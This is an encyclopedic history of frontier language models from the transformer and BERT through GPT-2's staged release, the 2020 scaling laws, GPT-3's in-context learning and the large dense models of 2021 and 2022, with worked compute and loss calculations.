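# How frontier language models developed, from GPT-2 to reasoning models and agents

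## How language models are trained, and the turn to pretraining in 2017 and 2018

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Frontier models are the most capable ones at the time of their release. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI released in 2019, continued whatever text a user typed. Later frontier models followed instructions, held conversations, read images and reasoned at length before answering. By 2026 they worked through long tasks as agents, using software tools and reading the results. All of these models still have a text predictor at their core. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the varied methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing what text prediction produces.

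### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI lets anyone download, has 201,088 entries.

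The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of multiplication and addition. It then produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the layers, and their count is the model's size. They start out random. In training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, which requires no human labeling because the correct token is already in the text. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable.

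Pretraining loss measures how good the predictions are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model, having read "I", gives "really" a probability of 0.02, then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 3.91, 1.39 and 3.00, and their average, 2.76, is the loss. In general:

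loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 16 here. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens. A second model that gave each correct token twice the probability would have a loss of 2.07 and a perplexity of 8. A drop of 0.69 in loss therefore means the typical probability of the correct token has doubled, and differences of a few hundredths can matter.

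Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same text. They also depend on the tokenizer, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) therefore measures loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token. At four bytes per token, a loss of 2.76 is almost exactly one bit per byte. If the text stays the same, loss can be used to compare models over many years. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models on one set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses these to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. As Raschka points out, loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, although the two have moved together surprisingly well.

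### The cost of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run performs. A simple estimate, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training, repeats included. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for computer code, contains a short derivation. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much, because it needs gradients with respect to both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. That adds 4N.

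Take Google's BERT, for example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) trained the larger version, which has 340 million parameters, for a million steps of 128,000 tokens each. The formula gives 6 × (3.4 × 10⁸) × (1.28 × 10¹¹), or about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This may well be too high, because they used shorter sequences for nine-tenths of the steps. If the number of sequences per step stayed the same, the true figure is about a third of this estimate.

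The formula also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For BERT at its full length of 512 tokens, this adds about 7% to the formula's total. At 100,000 tokens, the same network would use about fourteen times as much computation on comparisons as on everything the formula counts, so 6ND is far too low for training on very long texts.

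### Stages of a training run

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model is trained to predict the next token over a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. If given a question, it may well write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

Training after pretraining is called post-training. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks whether an answer is right. Engineers then build a harness, the software that passes tools and results to the finished model. Raschka roughly describes pretraining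 as putting knowledge into the model, post-training as making it accessible, and the harness as letting the model apply it.

### Benchmarks, the capability index and generations

Researchers usually measure how well models perform tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. SQuAD, for instance, has about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, and the model has to mark the words that contain the answer. The main weakness of benchmarks is saturation. Once models approach the top score, the remaining gap is largely due to noise and faulty questions, so researchers can no longer use the scores to distinguish good models from better ones.

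Models can overtake human scores on a test quickly. On SQuAD's first version the human score was 91.2. By December 2018 one system on the public leaderboard had reached 91.7, and the best BERT system scored 93.2. SWAG, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a sentence, came out in 2018, and within the year Devlin and colleagues reported 86.3% for BERT against 85.0% for a human expert (five human annotators together reached 88.0%). On SQuAD's second version, which added questions with no answer in the paragraph, BERT still scored below humans, at 83.1 against 89.5.

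A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score and is meant to avoid the problem of saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

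The index only partly avoids the problem. Epoch's 90% confidence interval is about 3 points wide for o3, a model from April 2025, but more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, probably because few of the benchmarks still separate the strongest models. A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, since the spacing between scores depends on the statistical model behind the index. It helps to read the index alongside other measures, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does with a mathematics-only index and the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate).

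A generation is a group of models from one period that share a training approach and a level of ability. Version numbers are an unreliable guide to a model's generation. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but o1 scores higher on the ECI, 143 against 138. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, whereas GPT-4.5 belongs with the models that answer directly.

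### Attention in place of recurrence

All of these generations build on a new network architecture introduced in 2017 and a new way of using unlabelled text that followed within about eighteen months, in 2018.

Until then the standard network for text was recurrent, most commonly a long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, at every step. Because each state depends on the one before, a computer can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499, however many processors it has. Information from the first token also has to survive 499 updates before it can influence the 500th.

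Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their network, the transformer, relates tokens to each other directly through attention, which works as follows:

1. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which tokens matter to which; values carry the content.
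2. For a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the passage. This gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the vectors' length, because long vectors produce large scores, and with large scores softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and leaves almost no gradient to learn from.
3. If the model's job is to predict what comes next, the network sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which hides them.
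4. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. The output for the token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

For all tokens at once, attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each attention layer, so that different "heads" could capture different relations between tokens, and then passed each token's vector separately through a small two-layer network. Each stack had six of these blocks. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark its position.

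None of this has to wait for an earlier token. In training the whole passage is known in advance, so one pass through the network yields a prediction at every position simultaneously, and the masking in step 3 ensures that each prediction uses only what came before it. A recurrent layer needs as many consecutive steps as there are tokens. An attention layer needs a constant number, and any two tokens are one step apart. The total arithmetic is not always smaller: attention's cost grows with the square of the passage length, and it is cheaper than recurrence only while the passage has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. What the transformer gained was a way to keep thousands of processors busy at once. (The gain applies to training. When a transformer writes, it still produces one token after another.)

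Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation. Their larger model scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a combination of several models. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a third of what the combination had used.

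### Transfer from unlabelled text

Translation had millions of sentence pairs to learn from, but most language tasks had only a few thousand labelled examples. Researchers trained a new network for each task, typically reusing only existing vectors for single words. Computer vision researchers, by contrast, had long been adapting networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to new tasks.

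Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that next-token prediction could serve as a general pretraining task for language, as ImageNet had for vision. Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had failed or had needed millions of documents from the task's field, which they blamed on the training technique. Their method, ULMFiT, trained a three-layer LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued the training on text from the target task, and then trained the network to classify, unfreezing one layer at a time so that it would not forget what it had learned. On most of six datasets, ULMFiT cut the error of the best earlier systems by 18 to 24%. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000, or on 10,000 if ULMFiT also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

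ELMo followed a month later and used language models only to supply extra input to existing systems. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained one LSTM to predict the next word and another to predict the previous one, froze both, and fed their internal vectors into those systems. The same word now had different vectors in different sentences. ELMo set new records on all six tasks they tried, and on SQuAD it raised their baseline score from 81.1 to 85.8. Each task still needed a custom-built network on top.

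OpenAI's GPT-1 combined this idea with the transformer. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues built a twelve-layer network from the half of the transformer that generates text, and trained it to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Aalto University's *Rise of GPT and Open-Weight Models* gives its size as 117 million parameters. They adapted the network to each task by adding a single output layer, rewriting the task as one continuous string of tokens, and fine-tuning all the parameters. The same network beat specialised designs on 9 of 12 datasets.

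Their control experiments suggest that pretraining mattered more than the transformer architecture. The average score fell by 14.8 points without pretraining and by 5.6 points when an LSTM replaced the transformer. The LSTM had only one layer, so the comparison was uneven, and the 5.6 points may overstate what attention contributed at this scale.

### Why BERT looked like the winner

BERT appeared in October 2018 and beat GPT-1 by a wide margin. Devlin and colleagues thought that reading only from left to right was a handicap, since the text after a word also helps to interpret it. But a network that sees the text on both sides cannot learn by predicting the next token, because it can already see that token. They instead picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a blank, and trained the model to restore the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one passage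 actually followed another.

The smaller BERT had 110 million parameters, to match GPT-1, and the larger had 340 million. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the larger one scored 80.5 to GPT-1's 72.8. Masking explains only part of that gap, since BERT also trained on about four times as much text. For a fairer comparison, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model of the smaller size on the same data with the same settings. It trailed the masked model by only 1.8 points (82.1 to 83.9) on judging whether one sentence follows logically from another, but by 9 points on a small paraphrase dataset and 10 on SQuAD. Adding a two-way LSTM on top recovered most of the loss on SQuAD but lowered the paraphrase score further.

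BERT also improved as the group enlarged it from 3 layers to 24. Its perplexity on hidden words fell from 5.84 to 3.23, and its accuracy rose on every task they checked, including one with only 3,600 training examples. Judged by the benchmarks of 2018, which mostly required a model to label a finished text or mark a passage in it, masked prediction was clearly the more promising approach.

It had drawbacks that those benchmarks did not measure. BERT learned from only 15% of the tokens in each passage, though this slowed its learning only slightly in Devlin and colleagues' tests. Every new task required labelled examples and a separately fine-tuned copy of the model. BERT could also fill gaps in a text but had no natural way to write one. A left-to-right model writes by repeatedly choosing a next token and adding it to the text. It can also score any complete text by multiplying the probabilities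 of the text's tokens, so it can attempt any task phrased as text by comparing how probable different continuations are.

Radford and colleagues had tested GPT-1 on tasks before fine-tuning it. To judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more probable next word. For exam questions, they picked the answer with the highest average probability under the model. The results were well short of the fine-tuned model's, but they improved steadily during pretraining, even though the model wasn't being trained for either task. This was a side experiment in a paper about fine-tuning, but OpenAI made it the main focus of its work on its next model, GPT-2.

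## GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had nearly the same design as GPT-1 but more than ten times as many parameters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported how well the model did on tasks it had not been trained for, rather than its results after fine-tuning.

### Why predicting text might teach tasks

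A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task). Earlier researchers had usually handled different tasks by adding a separate component to the network for each one. Radford and colleagues argued that the task can be specified in words instead. For example, a line of text can begin with "translate to French", continue with an English sentence and end with the French one. To predict the end of that line well, a model has to translate the sentence.

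The web contains many lines that demonstrate a task, such as translation, though nobody wrote them as training examples. The GPT-2 researchers found one in which a man complains about the word "perfume" and says he prefers the French "parfum". Knowing some French helps a model predict the word "parfum". The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

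This required varied text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had plenty, but much of it was unintelligible. The group instead collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a rough sign that somebody had found the link worthwhile. They removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it. The resulting corpus, which they called WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. An open imitation of it holds only about 9 billion tokens, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

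The group trained four models on WebText, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At first, only the largest was called GPT-2. Even for that model, loss on unseen text was still falling when training stopped.

### What GPT-2 could do without training

GPT-2 did best on tests that resembled its training task. It set records on 7 of 8 language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. One was LAMBADA, where a model must use a whole passage to predict its last word. GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity on LAMBADA from 99.8 to 8.6.

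GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a document. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers, but a fine-tuned system based on BERT was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document.

GPT-2's summaries were poor. OpenAI prompted it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. The summaries scored 21.4 on ROUGE, which measures overlap with human summaries. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2's translations from English to French scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French to English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system trained without paired sentences. It answered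 4.1% of factual questions correctly.

Radford and colleagues called this performance "far from use-able". Comparisons between their own runs were better evidence for their claim. Without "TL;DR:" the summary score fell by 6.4 points, so the prompt did change what the model was doing. The translation score surprised the group, because they had filtered out foreign-language pages and afterwards found only 10 megabytes of French in the corpus. The smallest model answered no more than 1% of the factual questions, which suggested that the models' limited size was a large part of the problem.

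### The staged release

OpenAI at first published only the smallest GPT-2 model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the larger models, the corpus and the training code. It called this decision an experiment, said it was unsure whether it was right, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. OpenAI estimated that the full model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

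Many researchers objected that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and invited alarming headlines, and that outsiders could not check results from a model they could not run. OpenAI essentially replied that the field would need norms for withholding research at some point and should start practising. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) added that releasing models from smallest to largest left time to study the risks and benefits of each.

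In May OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter model, partly because many others could by then have trained something similar, and gave selected partners the two larger ones. It released the smaller of those two in August and planned to release the last a few months later unless its partners' findings or actual misuse gave it a reason not to. MIT Technology Review reported that the company considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating. The full model came out on 5 November. Other groups had already released larger models, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the company wanted to complete one full test of the staged release process.

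Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported some evidence on the feared misuse in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They found a good deal of talk about misuse after the GPT-2 announcement, mostly when the press was covering language models, but few experiments since then and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups either. The critics were probably right about the immediate danger, but these observations don't settle whether the rehearsal was worth having.

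### The scaling laws

GPT-2's scores had risen with size, but four models are too few to show how far the trend would go. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a much more systematic study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured how pretraining loss depends on the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the training compute C, one at a time:

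- For N, they trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters until the loss had almost stopped falling, on an enlarged WebText of 23 billion tokens. Their count leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, because including it blurred the trend.
- For D, they trained a single network on subsets of the corpus, the smallest with 22 million tokens, and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped improving.
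- For C, they looked up the lowest loss that any size of model had reached with a given amount of compute, and corrected for the number of tokens per training step.

In each case the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is measured here in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each law holds only when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck.

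The exponents are small, so the loss falls steadily but each reduction requires a large increase in scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The first law gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one with 175 billion parameters, which is more than a hundred times larger. Perplexity, which measures the average uncertainty about the next token, falls from about 10 to about 5. The shape of the network had little effect by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

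The practical question was how to spend a larger budget. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into size. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this looks odd at first, because the exponent for data is the larger of the two and extra data should therefore help more. The advice rests on a further equation, fitted to the course of training:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

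S is the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are constants. The first term is the loss that the model would approach if training went on indefinitely, and the second is what it gives up by stopping early. At a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer steps. If one substitutes S = C/6NB, where B is the number of tokens per step, and looks for the lowest loss, the optimum lies where the second term is about a tenth of the first. Developers should therefore stop well before the loss levels off. The second term also shrinks quickly as training goes on, so a slightly longer run is enough to keep it at a tenth when the model grows. Nearly everything else can go into parameters:

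N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and estimated that this approach reaches the same loss with 65% less compute than training a smaller model nearly to convergence.

There were reasons for caution at the time. Hestness and colleagues (2017) had found that data should grow faster than model size, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the disagreement. (DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed in 2022 that the 2020 advice gave too little weight to data.) Kaplan and colleagues also had no theory to explain the laws, so it was hard to know how far to trust them. The reason for the power law was still an open question five years later, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*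 (2025).

The laws contradict each other if extended far enough. Under the recommended split of compute between model size and data, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the trend to break there or earlier.

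### GPT-3

GPT-3 tested these predictions at scale. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with the GPT-2 design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, which they called GPT-3, had 96 layers. The largest earlier model that used all its parameters for every token had 17 billion.

WebText was far too small to train GPT-3, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl. They trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled WebText and other good sources, and used it to cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training mix. The rest came from a larger WebText, two collections of books and Wikipedia. Training used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia more than three times.

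The compute follows from the formula C ≈ 6ND:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about ten times as much compute as Google had used for T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that held several records in 2020. GPT-3 had 16 times as many parameters as T5 but processed less than a third as many tokens. Following the fitted formulas literally would have meant an even larger model trained on less data, with between 300 and 500 billion parameters and fewer than 200 billion tokens.

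GPT-3's training run used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected the power law to break down. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it. The trend had continued for another two orders of magnitude in compute, which was a success for the forecast.

### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

A lower loss was of little use unless it made the model better at tasks. Brown and colleagues tested this with prompts alone and never changed the parameters. A few-shot prompt for translation looks like this:

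```
Translate English to French.
bread = pain
window = fenêtre
winter = hiver
horse =
```

The model continues the text, and the most probable continuation is "cheval". A zero-shot prompt has only the instruction and the last line. A one-shot prompt adds a single worked example. A few-shot prompt has as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once, usually between 10 and 100. Brown and colleagues called the whole phenomenon in-context learning. (Radford and colleagues had described all of GPT-2's tests as zero-shot, although their prompts for translation and factual questions did contain examples.)

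Three of the tests show how differently abilities can grow with size. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which the model had to answer without looking anything up. SuperGLUE combines eight language-understanding tasks designed to be harder than those in GLUE. All figures are percentages, and those for SuperGLUE are averages.

| Parameters | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | SuperGLUE, few-shot | Two-digit addition, few-shot |
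|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 50.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 60.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 31.3 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 51.6 | 63.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 66.9 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 100.0 |

TriviaQA scores rise fairly evenly with model size, as one would expect if larger models simply store more facts. GPT-3's 71.2% beat the best fine-tuned systems, including one that could search 21 million documents. Addition scores, however, jump from 12% to 56% when the model doubles in size, while the smooth loss curve shows no corresponding jump. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that steady improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

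GPT-3 probably did not just memorize the answers to addition problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their tests and found 17 of them, yet the model got 80% right. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit additions and 10% on five-digit ones.

On SuperGLUE's official test, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On the word-sense task, which asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the prompt didn't help. It was also weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was the cause, since such tasks require looking back and forth between two passages,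 which BERT was designed to do.

People found GPT-3's prose hard to distinguish from human writing. About 80 Americans judged whether short news articles were written by a human or a machine. They were right 52% of the time when the machine was GPT-3, and 86% of the time when it was a deliberately bad model.

OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. When OpenAI rescored the model on only the questions that did not overlap with the training data, most results barely changed. The company flagged the few results that looked suspicious.

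### Does the model recognise a task or learn it?

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in a prompt, or already knows the task from pretraining and uses the examples only to identify it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition.

The translation results clearly suggest that GPT-3 used examples to recognize a task it could already do. From French to English, it scored 21.2 BLEU with an instruction alone and 33.7 with one example. A single sentence pair is not enough to learn French, so the model must have had the ability already. The results on LAMBADA are similar. GPT-3 got 76% of the last words right zero-shot and 86% after a few fill-in-the-blank examples, which indicated that the answer had to be exactly one word.

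GPT-3's results on artificial tasks look more like learning. Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word and asked the model for the original. It got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. They thought the training text was unlikely to contain this exercise but couldn't rule it out, and people sometimes disguise words online in a similar way.

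Later researchers separated the two possibilities by changing the labels in the examples. Suppose the prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If the labels are random, the examples still show that the task is to judge reviews, but they contain no correct rule to learn. If arbitrary symbols replace the two words, the model can succeed only by working out which symbol goes with which kind of review. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, models did much better than chance with random labels, and using larger models or more examples helped little. With arbitrary symbols, it was mainly the larger models that succeeded, and they did better with more examples.

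*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used a harder test, in which the labels were swapped so that every good review in the prompt was marked "negative". Small models still answered according to the ordinary meaning of the words, while large models tended to follow the examples. This result is the hardest to explain by recognition alone, because what the model learned in pretraining favours the other answer.

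Experiments summarised in the same paper also suggest a plausible mechanism. Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression problems. Given a new set of points in the prompt, these networks predicted about as well as least squares, apparently by carrying out something like gradient descent inside their layers. This shows that a transformer can run a learning algorithm without changing its parameters. It is weaker evidence about GPT-3, which was trained on web pages and books.

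The two abilities seem to be partly separate inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed both through pretraining and found that they compete, and that models with more competition were worse at in-context learning. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and how much each explains varies with the task and the model. Recognition probably accounts for most of GPT-3's scores on familiar tasks such as translation and trivia, while the case for real learning is strongest for large models on unfamiliar rules.

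### Reactions in 2020

GPT-3 surprised people outside OpenAI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called its ability to do tasks from a few examples "surprising behavior" that had been mostly absent in GPT-2. Some of the people who built GPT-3 were less surprised. Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving.

Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had argued that making models and datasets ever larger was the wrong path. They noted that doubling model size had recently improved LAMBADA accuracy by only 1.5 points, and argued that text alone teaches a model too little about the world. GPT-3 then raised the LAMBADA record from 68% to 86%, which refuted their example but didn't address their argument about text. Brown and colleagues partly agreed with them. They expected pure text prediction to reach limits eventually,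 and suggested overcoming these by learning from human preferences, using reinforcement learning and adding images.

Most laboratories did not immediately build their own GPT-3. Few explained why, but cost must have been one reason. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 processors in a cluster that Microsoft supplied. A single V100 sustaining 30 trillion operations per second would have needed about 330 years to train the model, and just holding the finished model in memory took at least eleven V100s. OpenAI also kept the parameters private and offered access through a paid service, so outsiders could not build on the model directly.

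Benchmark results gave little reason to spend that much. A laboratory seeking the best score on one task could fine-tune T5, which had taken a tenth of the training compute, and usually beat GPT-3 by a wide margin. GPT-3's advantage was that a single model could attempt almost any task without new training data, but hardly any benchmark in 2020 measured that. When the AI Index came out in March 2021, GPT-3 was still the largest known model of its kind.

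## The race for parameters and its correction, 2021 to 2022

The scaling laws of 2020 implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on parameters, and GPT-3 seemed to show that this worked. Over the next two years, several groups trained models that were as large as GPT-3 or up to three times larger. All were dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and their designs were similar to GPT-3's. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that most were also trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. Compute in this table is the 6ND estimate.

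| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 | 300 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 530 | 270 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
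| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 540 | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| OPT | Meta | 2022 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | 176 | 366 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.1 |

PaLM's token count comes from the technology news site Synced (2022). OPT's is the planned length of its training schedule.

### What the larger dense models showed

*Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) described a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs with slightly more parameters than GPT-3, and compared the two directly. The small increase was a surprise at the time. Earlier trends had pointed to a successor at least ten times larger, according to *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post from August 2021.

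Training larger models was partly an engineering problem, because processors need about 20 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. Megatron-Turing NLG therefore needed more than 10 terabytes, and a single copy of it filled 280 processors. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reported mostly modest gains over GPT-3 with three times the parameters. With examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.2% on LAMBADA and from 79.3% to 82.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The gain was larger on a set of yes/no questions, from 77.5% to 84.8%.

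DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, looked more closely at where size helps. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared Gopher with smaller models trained on the same number of tokens from the same corpus. Gopher beat the best model with up to 7.1 billion parameters by more than 25% on 79 of 152 tasks and by a smaller margin on 57. It showed no gain on the other 16.

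Subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine and the humanities, benefited most. Reading comprehension also improved sharply. On RACE-h, a set of high school English exams, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6%, a little better than guessing among four answers, and Gopher scored 71.6%. Mathematics, logic and common sense gained much less, and on some tests, including high school mathematics, Gopher did worse than smaller models. On a fact-checking test, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from unverifiable ones. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models mainly knew more facts. They doubted that size alone would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

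Their comparison couldn't show whether adding parameters was the best use of the compute, because every model was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind had collected 2.35 trillion tokens but trained Gopher on only 13% of them.

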